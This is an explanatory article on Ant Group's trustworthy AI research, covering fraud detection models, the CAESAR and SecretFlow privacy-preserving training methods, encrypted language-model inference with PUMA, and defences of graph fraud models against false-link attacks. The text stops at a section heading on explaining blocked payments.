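# Ant Group's trustworthy AI research: robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness

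## Ant Group's four requirements for trustworthy AI and the reports that set them out

Ant Group is a Chinese financial technology company based in Hangzhou. It grew out of Alipay, a payment service started in 2004, and now also offers credit, insurance and wealth management to consumers and small businesses, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Ant Group Co., Ltd*. Ant uses machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, to detect fraud and assess credit. Trustworthy AI is the company's name for systems that are robust, explainable, privacy-protecting and fair. It has published research papers, joint white papers and free software on trustworthy AI, first for models that score payments and loans and later for language models.

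### Risk control and cash-out fraud

Risk control means deciding which payments, accounts or loans to allow, check or refuse. At Alipay, an engine called AlphaRisk does much of this work. When Alipay presented an enhanced version in 2020, it said the engine could respond to newly detected risks within a second and adjust risk profiles within a day, and that fraud losses had stayed under 0.64 in 10 million. If the rate refers to money, that is less than 64 yuan in every billion. The rate counts only the fraud that got through, so it could be low even if the system also stopped many honest customers by mistake.

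Cash-out fraud is a typical case. Ant Credit Pay, a product inside Alipay, lets customers buy on credit and pay Ant back later. *Distributed Deep Forest and its Application to Automatic Detection of Cash-out Fraud* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes how people abuse it. A shopper scans a seller's QR code and pays with Ant Credit Pay, but takes cash from the seller instead of goods and gives the seller a reward for helping. If the shopper never repays the credit, Ant bears the loss.

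On the payment record this looks much like an ordinary sale, and fraudulent sales make up a tiny share of the total. A model that passed every payment would be right nearly all the time and would catch nobody. Zhang and colleagues, a team from Ant and Nanjing University, dealt with the imbalance by weighting the samples. Their system builds on boosted decision trees, a method that adds one small tree of yes-or-no questions after another and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. In round $t$ the new tree $f_t$ minimises

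$$\sum_i w_i\left[\,l(y_i, F_{t-1}(x_i)) + g_i f_t(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} h_i f_t(x_i)^2\right] + \Omega(f_t)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the facts about payment $i$, $y_i$ is its label (fraud or not), $F_{t-1}$ is the prediction so far and $l$ measures how wrong that prediction is. The terms $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the error, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated trees. The weight $w_i$ is larger for the rare class, so a missed fraud counts more in training than a false alarm.

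The team then stacked ensembles of such trees in layers, a design called deep forest. Each layer passes its scores, together with the original facts, to the next. Trained on more than 100 million samples, the deep forest beat every method Ant had previously deployed for the task on several measures. Ant made the comparison on its own transactions. Its interest was financial, and the authors remark that even a small improvement in the model noticeably reduces losses.

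### The requirements and Ant's reasons for them

Accuracy on last month's payments is not enough for such a model. Fraudsters can change their behavior once their payments start to fail. A shopper may want to know why Alipay refused a purchase. A bank may hold information that would expose a dishonest seller but be unable to share it. The model may also reject some groups of customers more often than others without good reason.

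Wang Weiqiang, director of Ant's department for large-scale security machine intelligence, explained the company's four requirements for trustworthy AI around the time of the 2022 World AI Conference. He derived them from business needs, regulation and corporate responsibility. *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications*, published under AntTech, the name Ant uses for its technical posts, summarizes his explanation.

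Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct output when data are noisy, change over time or have been manipulated by an attacker. Attackers use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. Ant has a business reason for wanting robustness. Wang said that in security work, even a minor drift in the data can affect high-value targets. The company has built a scoring system for robustness tests.

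Explainability means being able to say which facts led a model to a given decision. In Wang's view, it became crucial as models grew from simple formulas into deep neural networks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *FinBrain 2.0*, a review by Ant and Zhejiang University, that logistic regression and tree-based models remain the benchmark in much of finance because they are accurate, interpretable and acceptable to regulators. Deep learning often predicts better but is hard to interpret, so a lender that switches to it for accuracy must do extra work to make its decisions explainable. To help with this, Ant combines its models with knowledge graphs, which store facts and expert knowledge as links between named things.

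Wang tied privacy and fairness to China's Personal Information Protection Law and Data Security Law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and ethical responsibility. Privacy protection requires that a system not disclose information about individuals or groups. Fairness requires that a model not treat groups of people differently without justification, and checking it requires a stated metric. Ant said that it quantifies fairness problems in search, marketing, security and credit, monitors them on dashboards, and reduces bias by retuning models or changing their prompts. AntTech's summary includes no metrics or results for this work.

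The definitions also vary slightly between Ant texts. Zhou and colleagues define robustness only as resistance to malicious attacks, which leaves out the noise and drift that Wang put first. They pair fairness with "inclusiveness", meaning serving customers a lender knows little about, such as small firms. Wider coverage is not evidence of fairness, because a bank can lend to many more small firms and still treat two similar applicants differently.

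The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which Zhou and colleagues cite, start from respect for human autonomy and the prevention of harm, then add fairness and interpretability. Ant's list does not include autonomy. It covers properties of a model that engineers can work on, but not whether a model should be making the decision in the first place.

Ant applies these requirements through what it calls a "full-link and full-lifecycle" method, which covers data, model, operation and platform. The reasoning is that problems can arise in any of these areas. For cash-out detection, this would mean checking whether Ant may use the payment records, whether the model withstands manipulation, whether anyone notices if its performance drops after launch, and whether the underlying software leaks data. Wang added that the method lets Ant put privacy and fairness safeguards in place before the market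 demands them. The principle is sensible, but AntTech's summary doesn't include an example that follows one model through all four areas.

### When the programme began, and under what rules

Company accounts date the programme differently. Zhou Jun, general manager of Ant's Financial Machine Intelligence Department and first author of *FinBrain 2.0*, said in a conference speech on 23 March 2022 that Ant had publicly released its trustworthy AI architecture in June 2020. AntTech's *Trustworthy AI in the Digital Economy* reports the speech, in a post that BestHub, a site that summarises technical articles, dates to 31 March 2022. Ant began to explore trustworthy AI in 2015 and settled on the four-part architecture step by step, according to 环球网's *Gartner发布金融领域AI影响力雷达,蚂蚁、谷歌、微软等成为全球代表厂商* (2023), a Chinese news report on the research firm Gartner's choice of Ant as one of its representative vendors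 for responsible AI.

The two dates can both be right, since one marks the start of exploration and the other the release of a framework, but they are not equally well supported. Research on parts of the programme clearly came before June 2020. BestHub's *Ant Group's AI Research Achievements in 2019* lists work on attacks against graph neural networks (models that learn from links between items, such as payments between accounts) from 2018 and on detecting adversarial inputs from 2019. Also in 2019, Ant's Yuan Qi spoke at a workshop on robust AI in finance whose title listed fairness, explainability, trustworthiness and privacy together (*Invited Talk by Yuan (Alan) Qi (Ant Financial)*, 2019). None of this evidence goes back to 2015, and the only source for that year is the news report, which introduces it with "it is understood" and cites no project or paper. The June 2020 date comes from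 a named speaker, but one looking back after twenty-one months.

On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share listing, which would have been the largest in the world. The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November 2021. On 7 July 2023 Fortune reported that Ant had been fined 984 million US dollars, and described the fine as the end of the technology-sector crackdown that had thwarted the listing. Ant does not cite the listing or the fine as a motive in its accounts of its trustworthy AI work. If the June 2020 date is right, the framework came out before the listing was suspended.

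Ant itself draws the link to the data laws, and it was citing regulation before either law existed. Its slides from December 2019, *Privacy and Personal Information Protection in the Fintech Industry*, described financial data use in China as heavily regulated and warned that misuse of such data may expose a person to discriminatory treatment. The following year, Zhou Jun presented Ant's privacy techniques to developers, and AntTech's *Privacy-Preserving Shared Intelligence* places that talk in the context of China's new Civil Code and its protection of personal data. The laws also create a market for privacy software. 环球网's *蚂蚁集团正式开源可信隐私计算框架“隐语”并设立CCF专项科研基金*, a report on Ant's release of free privacy software in July 2022, says that the new laws give the safe exchange of data a legal footing and that the industry sees such software as a key way to achieve it. Because Ant supplies this software,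 it is hard to separate compliance from business need.

### From a security survey to a white paper on large models

The first long document was the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2020)*, produced by a laboratory for data security and privacy protection. The laboratory was the first in a joint financial technology centre that Ant and Zhejiang University founded in 2019, and its co-directors were Professor Kui Ren of the university and Tao Wei, a vice president of Ant. It spent nearly a year on the white paper, which runs to almost 60,000 words and came out in December 2020. According to Zhejiang University (2020), the white paper classifies threats by whether they target the model, the data, or the system that carries them. It also weighs the strengths and weaknesses of recent research for different uses and different kinds of attacker, and proposes a systematic security solution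 for AI applications. The two partners named provably safe AI as their long-term aim. The evidence is therefore a survey of published research and includes no measurements of Ant's own models. Its subjects correspond to robustness and privacy. The university's announcement mentions neither explainability nor fairness, although by Zhou Jun's account Ant had made all four requirements public half a year earlier.

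Ant Group's unsolved problems appear more clearly in a list of 51 research topics, from databases to blockchain, that it offered to academics in 2021 through the China Computer Federation, a professional society. Around ten bear on trustworthy AI. One concerns the labels from which credit and payment models learn. When a system refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The company's past decisions therefore shape the data that train its next model, and Ant asked for ways to measure this distortion with causal inference and remove it. Ant described this as a problem of stability and accuracy, but it also affects fairness, because a group that the system has often refused leaves little data to show that the refusals were wrong.

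The list's other entries cover the remaining requirements. Ant wanted written explanations for its decisions on money laundering, risk checks and credit, so that users could follow the reasoning. It also wanted robustness tests with provable guarantees, and models that treat criminals and risk control as players in a game, each adapting to the other. It said its image-recognition models faced adversarial examples, theft and poisoned training data, and that deep learning always produces unrealistic confidence estimates for its predictions. On privacy, Ant cited the Data Security Law and acknowledged that cryptographic methods were difficult to deploy widely because they use so much bandwidth and computing power.

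In one topic, the requirements for robustness and privacy conflict. Fraudsters disguise their phones as different devices, and privacy rules push Ant to collect as little data from phones as possible, so the company asked for detection that stays reliable with less data. Fairness gets the least attention of the four requirements, with half a sentence in a topic on investment advice and marketing and a brief mention as an open problem in the topic on privacy. In the list, Ant asks for papers, patents and prototypes but reports no results, so the list is evidence of little beyond Ant's priorities.

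*FinBrain 2.0*, which appeared in September 2022, has the broadest argument of the four documents. Three of its five authors list Ant as an affiliation and three list Zhejiang University; Zhou lists both. The title refers to a 2019 framework for AI in finance. Zhou and colleagues review work on credit scoring, fraud, wealth management, personalised services and regulatory technology, and conclude that the field should shift its attention from performance to trust. Their framework has three layers, with financial data at the bottom, algorithms that meet the four requirements in the middle and business applications at the top. Staff use what they learn from the applications to improve the lower layers.

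Two cases from Alipay are offered as evidence that this can work. One is CAESAR, a method for training a fraud model on several parties' data without revealing that data. The other concerns loans to small firms, which often cannot get credit on suitable terms, partly because lenders know too little about them. Ant's researchers used public business registers to link firms through their directors, supervisors, executives and legal representatives. From these links, a model predicted which firms probably trade with one another, producing a map of supply chains. A graph neural network then tracked the map over time to estimate each firm's chance of default. The network also used an attention mechanism, which gives some inputs more weight than others, and the researchers say this offers "a certain degree of interpretation".

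In tests on Alipay's data, the links improved the predictive performance of credit scoring, though the review gives no figure. The review's account of the case does not cover whether a refused firm could understand the reason, or whether the model treats firms in different regions or trades alike. It may not treat them alike, since a firm's score now depends in part on its neighbours in the supply chain.

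Zhou and colleagues write that finance is "still a long way from having a truly trustworthy AI". They say that the path to putting it into practice is unclear, that even the definition of fairness remains ambiguous, and that most privacy research fails to meet the financial sector's needs for security, versatility, accuracy and speed. The requirements also affect one another. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which models trained for robustness were also easier to interpret. But a 2021 study found that adversarial training, which feeds a model manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them, produced marked differences between groups in both accuracy and robustness, even on balanced data. Greater fairness also usually reduces performance somewhat. If these findings are right, a company cannot treat the four requirements separately, because work on one may undo work on another.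 Research on these interactions is at an early stage, according to Zhou and colleagues.

By the following summer, the focus had shifted to large language models. On 7 July 2023, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released a white paper on progress in trustworthy AI with Tsinghua University and Ant. The three had already collaborated on Yijian, a platform for testing the security of AI models. AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper* outlines five chapters. The second covers the familiar topics of attacks, explanations, fairness on platforms, data security and privacy, and the third applies the same concerns to large models and AI-generated text and images. The fourth proposes tools and a framework for assessment and analyses some cases, and the last makes recommendations to companies and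 regulators. Li Qi of Tsinghua said the aim was to encourage companies' own motivation alongside outside regulation. The outline describes a synthesis of existing practice with case studies, and mentions no new experiments.

Ant publishes on trustworthy AI in separate papers with changing partners, not in an annual report. In 2024 it was one of seven organisations, including Baidu and China Telecom, that contributed to *AI 可信度分析* (2024), an analysis of AI credibility by CSA Greater China, an industry association for cloud security. Ant does report on fraud at regular intervals. Its half-year report of August 2022 is the basis for an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Ant Group's AI System Prevents Fraud and Protects Millions of Users* (2022). Press coverage of that report highlighted the figure of 160,000 bad accounts removed early.

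CAICT also changes partners, so it is easy to credit Ant with work it did not do. CAICT's AI security framework of December 2020, *人工智能安全框架* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020), lists Baidu, Tencent and three other organisations as co-authors, but not Ant. CAICT wrote the best-known Chinese text on the subject, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), with JD Explore Academy, a research institute of the online retailer JD.com. The white paper treats stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues and recommends privacy techniques, so it covers nearly the same four properties as Ant. It goes further on policy, calling for more legislation, commercial insurance against AI risks and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), names four earlier CAICT reports as its groundwork, including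 the 2021 white paper but not the 2023 paper with Ant and Tsinghua.

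## Privacy: training a risk model on data that two companies cannot show each other

A bank and a payment company often serve the same people, but the bank sees their salaries and loan repayments while the payment company sees their purchases and reports of fraud. A model trained on both sets of records would probably judge risk better than one trained on either alone, but competition and data protection law keep the companies from pooling them. CAESAR, the privacy method that Zhou and colleagues put forward in *FinBrain 2.0*, lets two companies train such a model while each keeps its own data. *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how CAESAR works and how it performed at Ant.

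CAESAR trains a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each fact $x_j$ about a payment a weight $w_j$, adds up the weighted facts and turns the total $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$z = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The S-shaped function on the right is the sigmoid. Training goes through the data in batches. For each batch, the computer compares the predictions $\hat{y}$ with the true labels $y$ (1 for fraud, 0 for an honest payment) and shifts the weights:

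$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\,(\hat{y}-y)^T X$$

Here $X$ is the table of facts for the batch, $|B|$ is the number of payments in the batch and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the model gives an honest payment a high risk, the update lowers the weights of the facts present in that payment. Both formulas use facts from both companies, so neither company can compute either formula alone.

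### Secret sharing and the problem of zeros

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. In arithmetic modulo 16, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 15. To share the number 5, its owner picks a random number such as 10, sends it to the other company and keeps 11, because 11 + 10 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. The number 3 splits in the same way into 7 and 12. One company now holds 11 and 7, which add up to 2, and the other holds 10 and 12, which add up to 6. Together, 2 and 6 make 8, the correct sum of 5 and 3. A company that sees only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, which could still be any number from 0 to 15. Real systems use the same method with far larger numbers, 64 bits long in Ant's case.

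Multiplication takes more work. The usual method needs a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $u$ and $v$ and their product $t$, all held as shares. To multiply $p$ and $q$, the companies reveal only the differences $d = p-u$ and $e = q-v$, in which $u$ and $v$ hide the real values. They then use the identity

$$pq = t + dv + eu + de$$

With $p=5$, $q=3$, $u=4$ and $v=9$, the triple's product is 4 modulo 16, $d$ is 1 and $e$ is 10. The right-hand side is 4 + 9 + 40 + 10 = 63, which is 15 modulo 16, the same as $pq$.

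Secret sharing is inefficient for risk control because most of the data is zeros. A table of payments may have a separate column for every city, with a 1 in one column and a 0 in all the others, and many customer profiles have gaps. In Ant's data, only about 0.02% of the entries were filled, or roughly 20 of the 100,200 for each payment. Ordinary software stores those 20 and ignores the rest. But secret sharing splits zeros, like other values, into two non-zero numbers, such as 9 and 7. Showing the companies which shares stood for zeros would defeat the purpose of hiding the data, so they have to send and process all 100,200 entries.

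*SecureML*, by Mohassel and Zhang, takes this approach. Data owners distribute their private data between two servers that do not collude. According to Chen and colleagues, one epoch (a full pass through the training data) requires the parties to exchange about $4nd$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of facts in each. For a million records with 100,000 facts each, that is 400 billion numbers. At 64 bits per number, sending them over a connection of 10 megabits per second would take about 700 hours.

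### One training step in CAESAR

CAESAR avoids sharing the data at all. Each company keeps its own table in the clear, and the two share only the weights, which are far fewer. Suppose the bank holds the table $X_a$, and the payment company holds the table $X_b$ and the fraud labels. Before training, they split the bank's weights into shares $w_{a1}$ and $w_{a2}$, and the payment company's weights into $w_{b1}$ and $w_{b2}$. The bank holds the shares numbered 1 and the payment company those numbered 2. The total for each payment then has four parts:

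$$z = X_a w_{a1} + X_a w_{a2} + X_b w_{b1} + X_b w_{b2}$$

The bank can compute $X_a w_{a1}$ by itself, and the payment company can do the same with $X_b w_{b2}$. For the two mixed terms, CAESAR uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, without decrypting anything.

To find $X_a w_{a2}$, the payment company encrypts $w_{a2}$ with its own key and sends it to the bank. The bank multiplies the encrypted weights by its facts, skipping every zero. It subtracts a random number from the encrypted result, keeps that number as its share and sends the rest back. The payment company decrypts this to get its own share. They handle $X_b w_{b1}$ the same way with the roles reversed, and each ends up with a share of $z$.

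Next comes the sigmoid, which additive encryption cannot compute. CAESAR replaces it with a cubic polynomial, $\hat{y} \approx q_0 + q_1 z + q_2 z^3$. Chen and colleagues compared several approximations and chose the minimax version, which keeps the largest error over a chosen range as small as possible. If the bank holds $z_1$ and the payment company holds $z_2$, the cube expands to

$$z^3 = z_1^3 + 3z_1^2 z_2 + 3 z_1 z_2^2 + z_2^3$$

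The bank encrypts $z_1$, $z_1^2$ and $z_1^3$ and sends them to the payment company. The payment company knows $z_2$, so every term is an encrypted number times a known one, and it can compute the encrypted prediction. It splits the prediction into shares and subtracts the labels to get the error. The companies multiply the error by their tables, again using encryption for the mixed terms, and each adjusts its shares of the weights. Then they move on to the next batch.

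The weights stay split until training ends. Earlier methods based on homomorphic encryption revealed the weights to a server or to the participants after every step, and an observer could use the sequence of weights to work out private data. Some also relied on a neutral third party, which Chen and colleagues point out may not exist in practice.

### Speed and accuracy at Ant

CAESAR exchanges about $7n + 2nd/|B|$ numbers per epoch, where $n$ is the number of records, $d$ is the number of features per record and $|B|$ is the batch size. With a million records, 100,000 features and batches of 4,096, that is about 56 million numbers, about 7,000 times fewer than SecureML exchanges. The reduction in running time is smaller, because encrypted numbers are much longer than secret shares and take computing power to produce.

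Ant tested the method with a merchant on data covering 1,236,681 payments, of which 28,112 were risky. Ant held the labels showing which payments were risky, along with 30,100 features, such as transaction amounts and customers' ages. The merchant held another 70,100 features, such as how often a customer visited. The team trained the model on the earliest 80% of payments and tested it on the rest, because a risk model in use has to assess payments made after the ones it was trained on.

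On a 10-megabit connection with batches of 4,096, CAESAR took 7.72 hours per epoch and SecureML took 1,005, a speedup of 130 times and the largest that Chen and colleagues report. With batches of 1,024, the average speedup was 40 times at 10 megabits, 25 at 20, 18 at 30 and 13 at 40. CAESAR's advantage is greatest with large batches, because the companies exchange encrypted weights once per batch, and on slow connections, because SecureML sends a lot of data. The SecureML times exclude preparing Beaver triples, so the full gap is wider. Training usually takes several epochs, so a full run with CAESAR would take longer than 7.72 hours.

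The joint model was also better than the logistic regression Ant could train on its own data. At a threshold where 90% of flagged payments were truly risky, it caught 35.98% of all risky payments, compared with 26.35% for Ant's own model. Chen and colleagues describe this gain of 9.6 percentage points as a 36.55% increase, which is correct in relative terms. SecureML's scores were identical to CAESAR's, so the gain comes from the merchant's additional data. The companies were not allowed to pool their data, so nobody could train an ordinary model on it for comparison, and the test cannot show how much accuracy is lost by approximating the sigmoid.

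A larger claim comes from Zhou Jun's speech of March 2022. According to AntTech, Ant had used CAESAR in joint risk-control projects with banks and improved the KS metric by 12–23%. KS, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures how well a model separates risky cases from normal ones:

$$KS = \max_t \left| F_{\text{risky}}(t) - F_{\text{normal}}(t) \right|$$

$F(t)$ is the share of a group with a score of at most $t$. A KS of 0 means the two groups have the same scores, and a KS of 1 means the model separates them completely.

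The 12–23% improvement in the bank projects is a company claim that does not appear in the CAESAR paper. The published evidence is the test with the merchant, in which KS rose from 0.9018 to 0.9415, or about 4.4%. A 12% rise from 0.9018 would take KS above its maximum of 1, so the bank projects must have started from weaker models. Credit models often do have a lower KS. If a bank's model started at 0.40, for example, a relative improvement of 12–23% would bring it to between 0.45 and 0.49, which would be a useful gain. But AntTech's summary does not give the bank, dataset or starting value, or make clear whether the percentages are relative.

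### What the security proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that CAESAR's encrypted multiplication and sharing steps are secure against a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. They show that a computer could convincingly imitate those messages using only the party's own input and output, so the party can learn nothing from the real messages beyond what that input and output reveal.

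This proof does not cover a party that breaks the rules, which might send malformed messages to draw out information or spoil the model. Some protocols guard against such cheating, but they require much more computation and communication, and even they cannot detect whether a company has entered false facts about its customers. The semi-honest assumption may be reasonable for two large firms with a contract and a reputation to protect, but it is harder to accept if one side gains from hiding fraud.

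By design, each company also learns something about the other's data. Before training, they match their customer records, usually with private set intersection, so each finds out which of its customers the other also serves. When training ends, each recovers the weights for its own facts. From these, the bank learns how strongly each of its facts predicts fraud in the payment company's labels, which reveals something about the labels themselves. CAESAR does not limit what a company can infer from its weights.

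The customer has no part in the protocol. In Ant's test, a person's visits to a merchant affected how risky Ant judged their payment to be, and the encryption worked equally well whether or not the person had agreed to that. A proof about the messages the companies exchange cannot show whether they should use the data this way, which is a question of law and policy.

### From SecretFlow to encrypted language models

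Ant released SecretFlow, called YinYu (隐语) in Chinese, as free privacy software in July 2022. It includes a two-party version of CAESAR and a method that uses only secret sharing. The *Linear Models* page of its documentation recommends secret sharing on a local network or a 10-gigabit connection, and homomorphic encryption where bandwidth is limited or delays are long. This agrees with Ant's test, in which CAESAR's lead shrank as the connection got faster.

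The software replaces the paper's cubic with a straight line, $0.5 + 0.125z$, which takes less computation but gives "probabilities" above 1 when $z$ is greater than 4. It also adds an option to keep the finished weights split between the companies, which prevents some of the leakage described above. The documentation warns that the labels may leak unless the data have more rows than columns. A model with as many weights as payments can fit every label exactly, so anyone who can run it on the training data can recover the labels.

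Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology independently tested SPU, the part of SecretFlow that runs ordinary machine-learning code on secret shares (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026, *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning*). A prediction with linear regression took about 0.08 seconds, roughly 600 times as long as without protection, whether the model used 10 facts or 500. That is still fast enough for many loan or payment decisions, though network delays between distant companies would add to it. The researchers found SPU easy to use but wrote that it "isn't that well maintained", with few updates each month.

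Language models are much harder to run this way. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system built at Ant on top of SPU, protects both the user's prompt and the model's weights. It splits every number into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them. Someone inspecting the shares on one server learns nothing, but anyone who combines the shares from two servers can read everything.

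Most of a language model's work is multiplying and adding, which suits secret sharing. The difficult parts are curved functions such as GeLU, which the model applies to numbers inside each layer. GeLU is almost 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to its input above 3, so PUMA needs polynomials only between −4 and 3. The largest error was below 0.0141. On language tests, the protected versions of three small models scored within 0.011 of the originals, without retraining.

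PUMA was the first system of its kind to run a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Given an eight-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), LLaMA-7B took about 200 seconds to produce one token, and the servers exchanged 1.8 gigabytes of data. A second token took another 164 seconds, a rate at which a hundred-token answer would take more than four hours. The three servers had a terabyte of memory each and a very fast connection. On the 10-megabit line from the CAESAR test, sending the data for one token would take about 24 minutes. Dong and colleagues assume semi-honest servers, and say that PUMA cannot stop attacks based on the model's answers.

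Progress since then has been limited. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. The largest model run this way had 13 billion parameters, while leading commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. They estimate that a model of about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours per token. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the papers, but every headline speedup also depended on something else, such as faster hardware or a simpler model. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

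Recent improvements in speed are modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made encrypted inference on graphics processors 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best earlier system of the same type. FuseFSS also assumes semi-honest servers that do not collude, and it normally protects only the user's input, because the model is public. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI services, notes that the company providing the model has to run the protocol, so a customer cannot add this protection alone.

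Ant's commercial service, SecretFlow Cloud, uses a different technology. Launched in July 2024, it hosts language models and runs them on graphics processors inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a computer where data can be processed out of reach of the machine's owner. The model runs on ordinary numbers inside the sealed area, so it avoids the huge overhead of computing on shares. But the customer has to trust the hardware and its maker, though a check called remote attestation can confirm that the expected software is running. In an announcement carried by the Italian news agency ANSA, Ant promised a working service in as little as ten minutes and a smaller gap in cost and speed between protected and ordinary use, but gave no measurements of that gap.

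## Robustness, explainability and fairness in fraud and credit models

Secret sharing and sealed hardware hide data from other companies, but they don't stop a fraudster from misleading the model. An account holder can change how they use an account until its risk score drops, and a model with these privacy protections will still compute the wrong score.

### Misleading links in a payment network

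Two accounts that use the same phone or pay the same shop may belong to the same fraud ring, so a graph neural network classifies an account partly by its neighbours. Fraudsters can exploit this, because anyone can create a link by making a payment.

*Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies this weakness in heterogeneous graphs, which contain several kinds of item, such as accounts, phones and shops. Two of the six authors worked at Ant and the others at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Models for these graphs often follow a metapath, a fixed sequence of link types. For instance, the metapath account–shop–account connects accounts that have paid the same shop. The researchers found that attacks tend to link the target to a hub, an item with many links.

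Their example uses academic papers and authors, but the arithmetic is the same for payments. Suppose a fraudster's account has paid two small shops, each with one other customer, and then makes a cheap purchase at a popular shop with 63 other customers. Counting itself, the account now has 66 neighbours along the metapath. If the neighbours' features are alike, HAN, a common network of this type, weights them equally, so the popular shop's 63 other customers receive 95% of the total weight. A random walk gives a more sensible figure. If it picks one of the three shops at random, and then one of that shop's customers, it reaches one of those 63 with probability 1/3 × 63/64, or about 33%.

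HAN does use attention to give dissimilar neighbours less weight. But its softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, never produces a weight of exactly zero, and 63 small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. The "attention purifier" that Zhang and colleagues designed, as part of a framework called RoHe, removes such neighbours altogether. For account $v$ and neighbour $u$, it computes a confidence score and then a purified weight:

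$$s_{vu} = \sigma(P_{vu}\,e_{vu}), \qquad \hat{a}_{vu} = \frac{\exp(m_{vu}+e_{vu})}{\sum_i \exp(m_{vi}+e_{vi})}$$

Here $P_{vu}$ is the random-walk probability, $e_{vu}$ measures how similar the two accounts' features are, and $\sigma$ rescales their product. The purifier keeps the $T$ neighbours with the highest confidence and sets their mask $m$ to 0. It sets $m$ to minus infinity for all others, which makes their weight zero. In the example, each customer of the popular shop has a random-walk probability of 1/192, compared with 1/6 for the other customer of a small shop, so a customer of the popular shop needs far more similar features to be kept.

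The team tested the purifier on three academic networks, classifying papers in ACM and Aminer and authors in DBLP. After training, they attacked 500 items in each network by adding false links. The scores below are micro-F1, the share of correct answers when each item belongs to one class.

| False links | ACM, HAN | ACM, with purifier | DBLP, HAN | DBLP, with purifier | Aminer, HAN | Aminer, with purifier |
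|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.904 | 0.332 | 0.936 | 0.346 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.902 | 0.096 | 0.864 | 0.134 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.882 | 0.060 | 0.808 | 0.102 | 0.802 |

A single false link severely degraded HAN's performance, and the purifier restored most of the loss. On Aminer, the purifier lowered the score by 4.4 points when there was no attack. A much simpler defence, which drops neighbours with dissimilar features, also did well. On DBLP it scored 0.802 with five false links, almost the same as the purifier, but only 0.816 with one. It does not work on Aminer, where the items have no features to compare. The purifier helped other networks less than it helped HAN. GTN used so much memory that the team could add only half of the purifier, and its DBLP score with five false links rose from 0.128 to just 0.172.

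None of this shows how the purifier would perform on payments. Zhang and colleagues cite a cash-out detector that Ant researchers helped to write as an example of the relevant models, but they did not test the purifier on it. In a payment network, unlike an academic one, a hub can itself be evidence of fraud. A seller who hands out cash to hundreds of shoppers is a hub, and a purifier that discounts links through hubs might discard the pattern that reveals the fraud.

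The test also leaves out attacks on the training data. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) covers attacks in which an attacker plants a pattern that later triggers a wrong answer, and it describes RoHe as a defence against false links. An advantage of the academic data is that outsiders can repeat the experiment with the code that BUPT-GAMMA released as *RoHe*, which is rarely possible with payment data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, says that proprietary data restrict reproduction and that many defences have passed tests only on simplified benchmarks.

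### Training on manipulated payments

Adversarial training is a more general defence, which teaches the model the correct answer for whichever altered version of each example confuses it most:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} l\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta_i$ within a permitted set $\Delta$, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the resulting error $l$. For images, $\Delta$ usually contains changes too small to see. For payments, it should contain changes a fraudster can make, such as splitting a purchase or waiting a day, but not changes that are hard to make, such as giving a new account three years of history. Zeng and colleagues point out that general research on adversarial attacks leaves out these limits of cost and plausibility.

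In his 2022 speech, Zhou Jun said that Ant had designed black-box attacks, which need only a model's answers, and had built a platform that feeds the resulting examples back into training. According to AntTech, this made decision boundaries smoother and models more robust, and in some cases improved accuracy on imbalanced data. The accuracy gain is plausible for fraud, where real cases are so rare that altered copies add useful examples, although adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. AntTech gives no dataset, attack strength or score, so it is unclear whether the gain is general or comes from one favourable test.

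Ant's recent robustness results with published scores are for images. In a 2026 contest on detecting AI-generated pictures, Ant's AI Security Lab came first among more than 500 teams, with an AUC of 0.9723 on the robustness test, according to Machine Heart's *Ant AI Wins CVPR 2026 Challenge*. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine picture. Such a detector can help identify forged identity photographs, but it does not detect false links between accounts.

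### Explaining a blocked payment

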